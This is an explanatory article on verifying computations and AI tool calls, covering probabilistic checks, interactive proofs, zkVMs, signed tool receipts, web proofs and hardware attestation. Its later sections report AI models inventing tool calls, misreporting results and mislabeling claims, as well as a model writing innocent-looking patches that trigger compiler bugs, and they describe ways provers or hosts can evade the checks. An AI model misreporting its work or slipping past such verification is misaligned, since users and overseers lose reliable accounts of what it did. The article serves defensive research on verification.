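If P passes, the self-corrector can find the remainder of 100 without relying on P(100). It works with numbers from 0 to 7,167 and then starts again from 0, which doesn't change any remainders because 7,168 is a multiple of 7. It picks a random x₁, such as 5,000, calculates x₂ = 100 − 5,000 + 7,168 = 2,268, and calls P on both. The correct remainders are 2 and 0, which add up to 2, the remainder of 100. Each of the two numbers, taken alone, is equally likely to be anything in the range. If P is wrong on at most a fifth of the range, each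 call fails with probability at most 1/5, so both calls are right with probability at least 3/5. The self-corrector repeats this with new random numbers and returns the most common sum.

The initial test requires many calls to the program. For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a self-tester that almost always passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and almost always fails those wrong on at least 1 in 16. To keep the chance of each kind of mistake to 1%, it needs about 6,900 rounds for the first rule alone, with three calls in each round. The self-corrector then needs only 56 rounds per answer, with four calls in each. The tester is therefore worth running only when a user needs many answers from the same program.

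These guarantees assume that P does not change between calls, but a provider could run a correct program during the test and a faulty one afterwards. The function must also obey rules like the two above. Multiplication, modular exponentiation and several polynomial operations obey such rules. Looking up a share price does not, because no such rule connects today's price of one share with the prices of randomly chosen others.

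### Spot-checking and the single wrong step

Spot-checking requires no such rules. The prover records the state of its computation after each step, and the verifier picks some steps at random, runs them again from the recorded state, and compares the outcomes. Suppose a share s of the steps is wrong. A random sample misses the wrong steps with probability 1 − s, and k independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so

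Pr[at least one sample hits a wrong step] = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The number of randomly chosen steps that must be checked depends heavily on the fraction that are wrong, but not on the total number of steps. If 1% are wrong, checking 459 steps finds an error with 99% probability, whether the computation has a hundred thousand steps or a billion.

| Share of wrong steps | Chance that 459 samples catch one | Samples needed for 99% |
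|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 44 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 46,050 |

The last row describes a computation of 10,000 steps with a single wrong one. The 46,050 samples exceed the number of steps because, under the formula, the verifier can pick the same step more than once. If it never repeats a step, it has to check 9,900 of the 10,000 for a 99% chance of finding the wrong one.

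Spot-checking is therefore much better at catching a prover that skips a lot of work than one that falsifies a result. A few dozen samples will almost certainly catch a provider that runs only half the steps to save money. But a provider that wants a portfolio simulation to show a higher return can run 9,999 steps correctly and change the number in the last one. The verifier can catch this by always checking the last step, but the prover can then alter an earlier step and compute everything after it correctly.

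*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of neural networks, checks a sample of training segments by running them again. For a small network, rerunning ten segments took 0.38 seconds, compared with 24.8 seconds for the full training. Ten random segments would include a false one 65% of the time if a tenth of all segments were false, but only about 10% of the time if 1% were. The complete procedure took 51.6 seconds, about twice as long as retraining, because it also includes a full reference run to decide how much deviation to accept.

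In very large systems, checking thousands of samples can take only a small share of the total computing work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that rerunning 50 batches of 64 model outputs each, 3,200 in total, would take about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computing work of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many models. Overheads probably raise that at least tenfold. If 0.1% of all outputs were wrong and scattered at random, 3,200 samples would include at least one wrong output about 96% of the time. But if the wrong outputs filled whole batches, the 3,200 outputs would amount to only 50 independent samples, and the chance would drop to about 5%.

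Freivalds' check is much more likely than spot-checking to catch a single wrong entry in a matrix product for the same amount of computation. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one round takes 3 million multiplications and exposes the error with probability 1/2. Spot-checking with the same number of multiplications would recompute 3,000 of the million entries and find the error 0.3% of the time. Freivalds' check multiplies the claimed product C by a random vector r. Each number in the result combines a whole row of C, so a wrong entry can affect it from anywhere in that row. Some proofs of general program execution use a similar effect. They encode the record of a run so that one wrong step changes a large part of it, and a few samples are enough to catch the error.

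### The specification behind each check

All of these checks compare a result with a specification, so they catch only the errors that the specification rules out. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051 but not that they are prime. McConnell and colleagues observe that it is easy to check that a sorted list is in order, but harder to check that it still has the same elements as the original. A checker that tests only the order would accept 1, 2, 3 as the sorted version of any list.

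Even matrix arithmetic can't be checked without a definition of a correct result. Veit notes that two programs for the same operation on 8-bit numbers can both match their description yet produce very different values, because the description doesn't specify the precision of the intermediate steps. He proposes written contracts that state the permitted inputs, a reference computation and a tolerance. Without a standard like this, a verifier can tell that two results differ but not which is wrong.

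A certificate depends less on the method than a proof that a program ran does. According to *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), a certificate proves the result rather than the computation, so it also detects bugs in the program. This also lets it expose a wrong tool choice if the specification describes what the user wants. For example, the 15% returned by the mean tool passes a check against the average of the yearly changes but fails a check against the constant yearly rate that turns 100 into 120.

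## How can the execution of any program be proved?

Most tools are ordinary programs with loops, conditions and tables, such as tax calculators or portfolio simulators. They return no witness, and few can be checked with a shortcut like Freivalds' check. A prover can still show that such a program ran correctly by encoding the record of the run so that the verifier only has to test it at a few random points. Checking the proof typically takes milliseconds, but producing it can take seconds to hours, even for a program that normally finishes in milliseconds.

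### From a program run to equations

A processor runs a program as a long series of small instructions, and it can record them in an execution trace with one row per instruction. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives a trace with three rows.

| Row | Instruction | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Store 3 at memory address −4 | | 3 |
| 1 | Store 1 at address −8 | | 1 |
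| 2 | Add the values at −4 and −8, store the sum at −12 | 3 and 1 | 4 |

Arithmetisation translates the rules of a correct trace into polynomial equations. If an addition reads a and b and writes c, its row must satisfy c − a − b = 0. To apply the same equation to every row, designers give each row an extra entry s, which is 1 for an addition and 0 for any other instruction. The equation s(c − a − b) = 0 then restricts only the additions, and s(1 − s) = 0 ensures that s is 0 or 1. Further equations require each read to return the value last written to that address.

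These equations use a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a prime p. On a 32-bit processor, numbers instead start again from 0 after 2³² − 1. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers have to rebuild every such feature from field operations. For addition, the rule becomes a + b = c + 2³²k, where k is 0 or 1 and c is less than 2³². A simple equation can't express "less than", so systems usually split a number into bytes and look up each byte in a table of permitted values.

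If the designers forget one of these conditions, a dishonest prover can prove a run that never happened. OpenVM, one of six systems that Wen and colleagues tested, had such a bug. The 12-bit code for −1 is 4,095, which OpenVM split into 255 + 256 × 15. It did not check that the number multiplied by 256 was at most 15, so a prover could use 31 and make the system calculate with 8,191. The researchers' testing program also found 14 new bugs across the six systems, and the developers have fixed them all.

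The arithmetic of the mean tool from the investment example fits into three equations. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the year-end values, u and v the two yearly changes in percent, and m the result:

- x₀u = 100(x₁ − x₀)
- x₁v = 100(x₂ − x₁)
- 2m = u + v

For 100, 150 and 120, the solution is u = 50, v = −20 and m = 15. The prover supplies u and v as a witness, so the equations need no division. If the changes were not whole numbers, the program would have to round them, and further equations would have to define the rounding.

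### Why one wrong value shows up almost everywhere

Testing every equation on every row would take about as long as running the program again. The prover therefore encodes each column of the trace as a polynomial. The column of written values above contains 3, 1 and 4. Modulo 101, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 takes these values at t = 0, 1 and 2, namely

f(t) = 53t² + 46t + 3.

If a dishonest prover changes one of the three values, writing 5 in the last row instead of 4, the polynomial becomes 3t² − 5t + 3. It agrees with the correct polynomial at t = 0 and t = 1, where the columns agree, and differs at the other 99 of the 101 points. Comparing the two polynomials at a single random point would therefore expose the wrong value with probability 99/101.

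This holds for any two different polynomials of degree at most d. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere, and such a polynomial has at most d zeros. For a random point r from a field F,

Pr[p₁(r) = p₂(r)] ≤ d/|F|.

*Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) gives this as a simple version of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. For a trace with a million rows and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability is less than 1 in 2 trillion.

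The verifier knows the equations but has no correct trace to compare with. It can reduce a million equations to a claim about one sum. Suppose it multiplies the left side of an equation in each row by a random weight and adds the results. The total is 0 if every row obeys the equation. If any row breaks it, the total is still 0 with probability at most 1/|F|, by the same argument as for Freivalds' check. In practice, a formula produces the weights from a few random numbers, which raises this probability slightly.

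### The sum-check protocol

In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a way to check such a sum without adding up its terms. Numbering the rows in binary turns a sum over all rows into a sum of some polynomial g over all combinations of 0s and 1s.

For example, let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, modulo 101. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the prover claims that they add up to 9.

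1. The prover leaves the first input open and adds over the second. It gets g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 2 and sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 3, and calculates 5 × 3 + 2 = 17. The prover must now show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 17.
3. The prover sends g(3, Y) = 3Y + 7. The verifier checks that 7 + 10 = 17.
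4. The verifier picks a second challenge, say 5, and calculates 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. It then evaluates g itself. Since g(3, 5) = 15 + 6 + 1 = 22, it accepts.

The verifier evaluated g once instead of four times. With 30 inputs, the sum would have more than a billion terms, but the verifier would still evaluate g only once, after 30 rounds.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. It can't send the correct line, 5X + 2, because that line's values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 7, which don't add up to 10. It might send 6X + 2, whose values are 2 and 8. The two lines meet only at X = 0, so any other challenge leaves the prover with another false claim. If the challenge is 3, the prover must then show that a sum is 20 when it is actually 17. It might send 6Y + 7, since 7 + 13 = 20, but this line meets the correct one, 3Y + 7, only at Y = 0. If the next challenge is 5, the verifier gets 37 from the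 prover's line and 22 from g, so it rejects the claim.

A false line agrees with the correct one at no more than one point. The prover escapes only if one of the two challenges hits such a point, so the soundness error is at most 2/101, or about 2%. For n inputs and degree at most d in each, the same reasoning bounds the error by nd/|F|. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) proves this bound by considering the first round with a wrong polynomial and adding up the chances of escape over all rounds. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) states its main bound using the total degree, which is 2 for g because of the term xy. That would give 4/101, but the paper also notes that using the degree in each input separately gives a tighter bound.

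The verifier must also reject polynomials whose degree is too high. Modulo 101, a polynomial of degree 100 can take any value at each of the 101 points. The prover could send one that equals 5X + 2 everywhere except at X = 0, where it equals 3. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 10, and it would pass 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

At the end of the sum-check, the verifier has to evaluate g, which is a problem if g depends on intermediate results that only the prover has. The GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, solves this for computations in the form of a layered circuit. Each gate takes two values u and v from the layer below it and returns, in the notation of *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026),

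au + bv + cuv,

where the public description of the circuit fixes a, b and c. A gate with a = b = 1 and c = 0 adds, and one with a = b = 0 and c = 1 multiplies. Any circuit of logic gates has an arithmetic equivalent, according to *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012), though it may not be the most compact one.

Suppose a user holds 3 units of a fund priced at 5 and 2 units of a fund priced at 4. The circuit has these four inputs at the bottom, two products above them (15 and 8), and the sum of the products at the top. The prover claims that the sum is 23. It sends the line 15 − 7t, which equals 15 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1. The verifier checks that 15 + 8 = 23, picks the challenge t = 3, and evaluates the line there to get −6.

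The prover must now show that −6 is correct. The true line is (1 − t)(3 × 5) + t(2 × 4), so at t = 3 its value is −2(3 × 5) + 3(2 × 4). This is again a sum with one term per product, and a second sum-check reduces it to the values of two other lines at a single random point. One line runs through the quantities 3 and 2, and the other through the prices 5 and 4. The verifier has the quantities and prices, so it can calculate those values itself without working out either product.

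In the general protocol described in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), each sum-check turns a claim about one layer of a circuit into a claim about a random point of the next, until the verifier reaches the inputs. If the claimed output is false, the claim about each lower layer is almost certainly false too, and the verifier finds that the last one doesn't match the inputs.

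*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) reports that the verifier's work grows linearly with the number of layers and inputs, but only logarithmically with the number of gates. The protocol therefore suits wide, shallow computations, such as ten thousand portfolio simulations run in parallel, better than one long chain of steps. For D layers, S gates and a field of size |F|, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives an error bound proportional to D log S / |F|. With a hundred layers, a billion gates and a field of size 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵, up to a constant factor.

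GKR also requires exact arithmetic, but financial tools usually round. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends the protocol to rounded numbers and analyzes the numerical error at every step.

### Proofs that need no conversation

In both protocols the verifier must be present to send challenges. A customer who receives an answer by email, or an auditor who examines it a year later, needs a proof that the prover can write down once.

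Probabilistically checkable proofs were an important step towards this. Such a proof is a long text that the verifier can check by reading a few bits at random positions. By the PCP theorem of 1992, every statement with an ordinary proof of reasonable length also has a probabilistically checkable one, and the verifier reads the same number of bits however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof and accepts a false statement with probability at most 1/2. Repeating the check lowers this probability. A few bits are enough because the encoding spreads every error over much of the text, as the polynomial through 3, 1 and 5 did on a small scale.

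The text is still longer than the trace, so sending all of it would take even more communication than sending the trace. In 1992 Joe Kilian proposed that the prover keep the text and send only a commitment to it. The prover uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains, which it sends as the commitment. When the verifier asks for an entry, the prover returns it with the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a billion entries, about 30 hashes are enough. The prover can't change an entry after seeing the question, because the recomputed hash would no longer match the commitment.

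The remaining interaction consists of the verifier's questions, which in these protocols are random numbers. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 how the prover can compute these numbers itself instead, each as a hash of the claim and everything it has sent so far. The verifier later recomputes the hashes.

The hash must cover the prover's messages so that the challenge is determined only after they are chosen. In the sum-check example, a prover that knew the first challenge would be 3 could falsely claim a sum of 10 and send 25X + 43 instead of 5X + 2. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 10, and its value at 3 is the correct 17. The prover could then continue honestly and the verifier would accept. With the Fiat–Shamir method, changing the line also changes the challenge, so matching the correct value at 3 no longer helps the prover.

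A dishonest prover can still try false lines in private until the hash gives a value that lets one pass. Modulo 101, this takes about a hundred attempts. Real systems use parameters that require more attempts than anyone could make. Their guarantee therefore holds only against provers with realistic computing power, and it depends on the strength of the hash function.

A proof of this kind is a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Argument" refers to the limit on the prover's computing power, and "of knowledge" means that a prover can only produce the proof if it has a valid witness, such as a correct trace. One way to build a SNARK combines the pieces above:

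1. The prover runs the program, encodes the columns of the trace as polynomials and commits to them.
2. A hash of the commitment determines the random weights for the rows.
3. The prover shows by sum-check that the weighted sum is zero, with hashes as challenges.
4. The prover gives the values of the columns at the final random point, with evidence that they match the commitment.

Other SNARKs combine the equations differently, and the choice affects what the verifier has to trust. Groth16, which is widely used, produces proofs of a few hundred bytes but needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. STARKs, which rely on hashes, need no trusted setup but produce larger proofs.

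### Virtual machines that prove compiled code

Developers once had to write a separate circuit by hand for every computation they wanted to prove, which was slow and led to errors. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, replaces these circuits with one set of equations that describes a whole processor, usually one with the open instruction set RISC-V. It can prove the execution of any program compiled for that processor.

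*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes the zkVM workflow. A developer writes the program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it with an ordinary compiler. The zkVM runs the compiled file and records the trace, and the program marks which of its outputs are public. The prover then produces a proof from the trace. The verifier can check this proof without running the program or receiving the trace, using only the public inputs and outputs and an identifier of the compiled file.

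Long programs produce traces too large to prove in one piece. *zkStruDul* (2025) explains the usual solution, in which each step also verifies a proof that all the earlier steps were correct. The last proof then covers the whole run. According to *vApps* (2025), a system can first produce a STARK and then compress it into a much smaller proof, such as Groth16, though this requires a trusted setup.

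A program in a zkVM has no operating system. It can't look up a share price on the web, so the prover has to supply the price as an input, and the proof doesn't establish that the price was right.

### What "zero-knowledge" adds

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Tan and colleagues write the statement as F(x; w) = y, where F, x and y are public and the prover may keep w secret. In one application, *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (Ismayilov, 2026) lets asset managers prove the risk and expected return of a portfolio without revealing how much of each share it holds.

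Zero-knowledge protects the prover's secrets but doesn't make a false result harder to prove. A user doesn't need it if she supplied the values 100, 150 and 120 herself and only wants to know that the mean tool ran correctly. Despite their name, zkVMs don't always provide zero-knowledge, and *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) considers "validity proofs" a better description of what they produce.

The property also hides nothing from the prover, so a user who wants to keep her holdings secret from the provider has to produce the proof on her own device. *report q1*, a benchmark of proof systems for phones, found that many systems need 2 to 10 gigabytes of memory, which is more than a phone app can use.

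### What it costs to prove ordinary programs

*Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements of ordinary programs. The researchers ran 58 programs on two popular zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The programs included statistical calculations, text search, matrix operations and a small neural network, so several resemble tools a language model might call.

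| Proving time in seconds | Fastest program | Median | Mean | Slowest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | 0.53 | 3.83 | 60.85 | 2,071 |
| SP1 | 0.38 | 1.90 | 8.89 | 206 |

These figures are for programs compiled without optimisation. Standard compiler settings improved proving time by about half on average. But the researchers had reduced the inputs of several programs to keep proving feasible, so full-sized tasks would take longer. The mean is far above the median because a few programs took most of the time. A program as small as the mean tool would probably be among the faster ones to prove.

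Proving a program's execution appears to be slower than running it normally. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) ran a small C compiler in RISC Zero on 200 random programs. The median compilation took 78.91 seconds with a proof, about 8,600 times the median of 0.0092 seconds without one.

Ismayilov's portfolio software is closer to a real financial tool. It improves a set of candidate portfolios over many rounds, and the prover makes a separate proof for each round. On a standard test problem, one round took 8.43 million processor cycles and 1,947.8 seconds to prove. The final Groth16 proof was 260 bytes long and took 2.84 milliseconds to check. The system compressed it from a STARK that was 222,668 bytes long and took 11.61 milliseconds to check. A test with real share prices from Hong Kong ran for 1,000 rounds. If each round took as long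 to prove as one on the standard problem, a single prover would need more than three weeks.

Decimal arithmetic accounts for much of the zkVM's work in that application. Calculating the risk and return of the Hong Kong portfolios took 17% of the time on an ordinary processor but 74% of the cycles in the zkVM. RISC Zero has no built-in operations for decimal numbers, so it imitates each one with many whole-number instructions. A developer could avoid some of this extra work by writing the tool to calculate in whole hundredths of a percent.

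A single proof often costs little. *Unaligned Incentives* uses Google's cloud prices to estimate that proofs of blockchain workloads that took 91 to 600 seconds to generate cost between $0.13 and $0.85. At the same hourly rate, a four-second proof would cost less than a cent, and proving a round of Ismayilov's test problem would cost just under $3.

More hardware makes proving faster. Succinct, the company behind SP1, claims in *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* that it can prove 99.7% of the blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain in under 12 seconds each, using 16 graphics cards. This is the company's own figure, for a task that it has worked hard to speed up.

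These results are difficult to compare because the studies used different programs, proof types and machines. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, ran several kinds of system on the same tasks and found that none was best overall. The zkVMs needed more memory and produced larger proofs than specialised circuits, but they do not require the developer to write a circuit. None of these benchmarks includes a large language model, and running one takes far more computation than running most of the tools it calls.

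### What the proof establishes

For a program f with public input x and public output y, a valid proof shows that running f on x gives y. If f also takes a private input w, the proof shows that there is some w for which running f on x and w gives y.

Here f is the compiled file whose identifier the verifier used, so the verifier has to know which program that identifier stands for. A provider could write a program that returns 15% for every list, call it "average return", and produce a valid proof that it ran. The verifier can detect this by compiling the published source code itself and checking that the result has the same identifier.

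Even then, the compiled file may not do what its source code describes. Tan and colleagues tested 88 known compiler bugs on SP1, and 48 of them made a program output a wrong result that the zkVM would still prove. This rarely happens by accident. They found no case in 13 existing programs where a bug changed the output. But when they asked a language model to write harmless-looking improvements that would trigger a known bug, it succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. One of these patches affected a photo editor. Its source code was correct, so reviewers who read only the source would find nothing wrong, but when a user asked for the strongest darkening, the compiled program returned the original picture.

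The proof system can have bugs as well. In September 2026 the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. Tan and colleagues report that Payy's own circuit was correct and that the fault was in the proof software underneath it.

If the compiler and the proof system work correctly, the user in the investment example can receive a proof that the mean tool, run on 100, 150 and 120, returns 15%. By comparing this output with the number in the model's answer, she can detect whether the model or the provider changed it. The proof doesn't show whether the mean was what she wanted, and the provider could just as easily prove that the compound tool returns 9.54% on the same list.

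## How can a user know that a tool call took place?

Many tools do things that a proof of execution can't cover, such as sending an email or fetching a share price from an exchange. For these calls, the user needs evidence of an event outside the program. The simplest kind is a receipt, a signed record of which tool ran, the arguments it ran on and the result it returned.

### Receipts that the model cannot forge

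Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a receipt scheme called NabaOS, which works in five steps:

1. The model requests a call, and the runtime runs the tool.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an identification number, the tool's name, the time, a hash of the arguments and a hash of the raw output. It also stores the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as prices or the senders of emails.
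3. The runtime signs the identification number, the name, the time and both hashes with a secret key that the model never receives.
4. The model receives the raw output and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, a tool output, an inference or a report that nothing was found.
5. A separate program looks up each receipt that the model cites, checks the signature and compares the claim with the stored facts.

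Suppose the compound tool returned 9.54% in the investment example and the model writes 15%. The program flags the claim because it doesn't match the stored fact. If the model never called a tool, as often happened in Gurram's tests, it has no receipt to cite and can't produce a valid one without the key.

The receipt also names the tool, so a reader who knows the difference between the two averages can see which one the model used. But the program compares the answer only with the result of the tool that ran. If the model called the mean tool and reported 15%, the claim matches the receipt, and the answer can get NabaOS's top rating, "Fully Verified".

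Basu states that a receipt's signature protects the number of results, but the published formula leaves out that number and the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change "3 emails" to "5 emails" without invalidating the signature. Anyone who had kept the raw output could still detect the change by checking that output against its hash and counting the emails again.

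Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Basu inserted an error into an otherwise correct answer in 1,200 of them, with 200 errors of each type. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that looks for signs of fabrication in the answer and uses no receipts.

| Inserted error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A call that never took place | 94.2% | 65% |
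| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong value | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| A web source that the model never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS added about 12 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free scenarios. Basu's headline detection rate is 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%. Each type of error was equally common, so weighting doesn't explain the difference. A lookup should find every invented receipt number, but 5.8% of the invented calls went undetected, and Basu doesn't explain why.

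The check for inferences presented as tool output relies partly on the model's own labels, so a model can weaken it by labeling everything as tool output. Claude omitted the labels in about 8% of answers, and open-weight models omitted them in 15%. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones, and that a receipt may not expose a misleading paraphrase.

### Receipts compared with zero-knowledge proofs

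Basu gives three reasons for preferring receipts to zero-knowledge proofs in personal assistants. Proofs take too long (minutes per query for zkAgent, which places tool results inside a proof). They usually need special hardware. And a proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that its answer is true, because a model can run as designed and still invent a figure.

The first two reasons apply to proofs of the language model's run. For ordinary tools, Gassmann and colleagues often needed only seconds for a proof. The third reason is correct, but receipts have a similar limit, since they show what a tool returned but not whether that output was correct.

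The two methods also protect against different parties. A proof can convince a user who distrusts the provider, while a receipt convinces only someone who trusts the runtime. Basu argues that users of a personal assistant rarely worry about a swapped model and mostly want to know whether the assistant's claims are true. He adds that a system could combine both methods. For a user who runs the runtime or trusts whoever does, catching most of the model's mistakes is worth the 12 milliseconds it takes.

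Another restriction of NabaOS comes from its use of HMAC signatures, in which the same secret key both creates and checks a signature. A customer who had the key to check receipts could therefore also forge them. Public-key signatures avoid this because a secret key creates them and a separate public key checks them.

### Matching the answer to the right receipt

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses public-key signatures and keeps the secret key out of the agent's reach. The software works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. It runs a separate program, a proxy, between the agent and each tool server. The proxy holds the key and signs a receipt for every call, so a malicious plug-in inside the agent's process won't find the key there. This protection fails if the agent can reach the outside world another way, such as through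 a command line.

Each of the proxy's receipts records whether the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the request before running it, or the server crashed. Only a successful call can support a claim that something was done, so the model can't use the receipt of a failed payment as evidence that the money arrived. Before the user sees an answer, a small classifier searches it for claims of completed actions, and a program then looks for a receipt of a successful call that matches each claim.

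On 250 stored examples, Epistemic Guard judged 93.2% of answers correctly, compared with 86.8% and 86.4% for two much larger language models used as judges. However, 100 of these examples came from conversations without tools, where there were no receipts to match. On 60 live runs through the proxy, accuracy fell to 76.67%. The software caught 25 of 26 false claims but flagged 13 of 34 acceptable answers. Seven of those false alarms were honest reports that an attempt had failed, and the other six involved tool names that the software didn't recognise. One of the larger judges scored 80% on the same runs, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

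The receipts did help, since accuracy on the live runs was only 58.33% without them. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads to one retry, whereas a missed false claim can end up in the agent's memory and affect later work.

A valid receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. A fund seller could, for example, support a false return with a genuine receipt from a calculation about another fund. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this problem with a record that ties four things together:

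- the exact position of the claim in the agent's answer;
- the passage in the source that is supposed to support it;
- the version of that source;
- the ordered list of everything the agent did up to that answer.

A single hash covers all four parts of a record, so moving any part to another record changes the hash. The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempted swaps. When claims were moved between records, a citation with a separate activity log exposed 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this only to 23%, while the record with the joint hash exposed 99%. Creating and checking a record took less than a millisecond.

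Even an intact record doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested a checker that simply compares words on 16 claims designed to defeat it, and it accepted all of them. A better checker, which compares meaning, still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs. Their method also assumes an honest recorder. The hash involves no secret key, so a dishonest provider could compute a consistent hash for a run that never happened.

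### Signatures from the tool's own server

A provider that operates the runtime also holds its signing key, so the provider can sign a valid receipt saying that the compound tool returned 15% even if it didn't. The user therefore needs evidence from someone the provider doesn't control.

When the tool belongs to another organisation, such as a stock exchange, that organisation's server can sign its own responses. The provider can pass the signed response on but can't change it. The signature should cover the request as well as the response, or the provider could present the price of one share as the price of another. It should also cover a new random number that the user supplies, or the provider could reuse last month's price. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses such a number to make each proof valid for only one request and one action.

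This solution requires the server's owner to add the feature. Most web servers already protect their responses with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, but a normal TLS connection gives the client no evidence to show anyone else. Once connected, the client and the server share the same session keys, so the client could forge a response and protect it exactly as the server would have.

### Proofs about a recorded web session

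Web proofs, also called zkTLS, produce such evidence without any change to the server. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, use them for agents whose runtime belongs to one company, the host, while the model and the tools run on other companies' servers. They treat the host as the adversary. An independent party called a notary takes part in each connection:

1. The host and the notary together play the role of the client. Neither can complete the connection alone.
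2. The server responds as it would to any other client. Only the host can read the response.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the recorded exchange, without learning its contents or which server took part.
4. The host reveals selected parts, such as a price but not its password. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

The user no longer has to trust the host's account of the exchange, but she must trust the server, and trust the notary not to help the host. If the host obtained the notary's signing key, it could forge proofs. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's role among several organisations or running it on trusted hardware, which made their sessions about 12% slower.

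The VET framework combines the evidence for individual calls. A public document lists the agent's model and tools, along with the kind of proof the verifier should demand for each. The verifier accepts an output only if every proof is valid and the recorded exchanges together form a single run of that agent.

The proofs cover the model's responses as well as the tool results, so a verifier can also check which tool the model requested. If the model's server returned a request for the compound tool, the host can't pass off a request for the mean tool as the model's choice. The proofs don't show whether the chosen tool suited the question. VET also relies on the honesty of the company behind the model's server, so it offers no protection if that company runs a cheaper model than it advertises.

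Across five models, a web proof made the first request 16% to 77% slower. The delay grew as conversations got longer, because each request contains the whole conversation so far. By the 32nd message, requests with a proof took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as requests without one. Four of the five models took more than three times as long by then, although Grigor and colleagues describe the total time as typically below that. Their trading agent, VeriTrade, took 5.8 seconds for each proven decision, but a delay of a few seconds matters less when decisions are infrequent.

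VET has no defence against a host that chooses which outputs to show. The host could ask VeriTrade for a decision ten times and submit only the one it prefers, with a valid proof. It could also present an old proof as new.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, place the check of the web session inside a zkVM, together with the agent's own program. At each turn of a conversation, the zkVM:

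- checks the server's certificate;
- derives the session key;
- decrypts the response and checks its authentication tag;
- compares a hash of the response with a public value;
- runs the agent's registered code on the response.

As in proofs of long programs, each proof also covers the previous one, so the latest proof covers the whole conversation in order, including the web requests and the agent's code that runs between them. However, the checks on the web session expose a false response only if an outside party kept the host from controlling the full session key during the connection. Otherwise, the host could encrypt a response of its own and pass all of these checks.

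The extra coverage makes proofs slow. On an Apple M1 computer, the program for one turn ran in less than 20 milliseconds, but generating its proof took 38 to 40 seconds. Verifying the proofs took 43 milliseconds after the first turn and 93 after the third. A host can still show the proof for the second turn and hide the third, because a valid chain doesn't show whether more turns followed.

### Hardware attestation

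Some processors can run a program in an area that the machine's owner can't read or change. While loading the program, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that comes from the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. The verifier compares the hash with that of the code it expects. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023), which describes a general architecture for such checks, calls the hash a "measurement" and the component that everyone has to trust a "root of trust".

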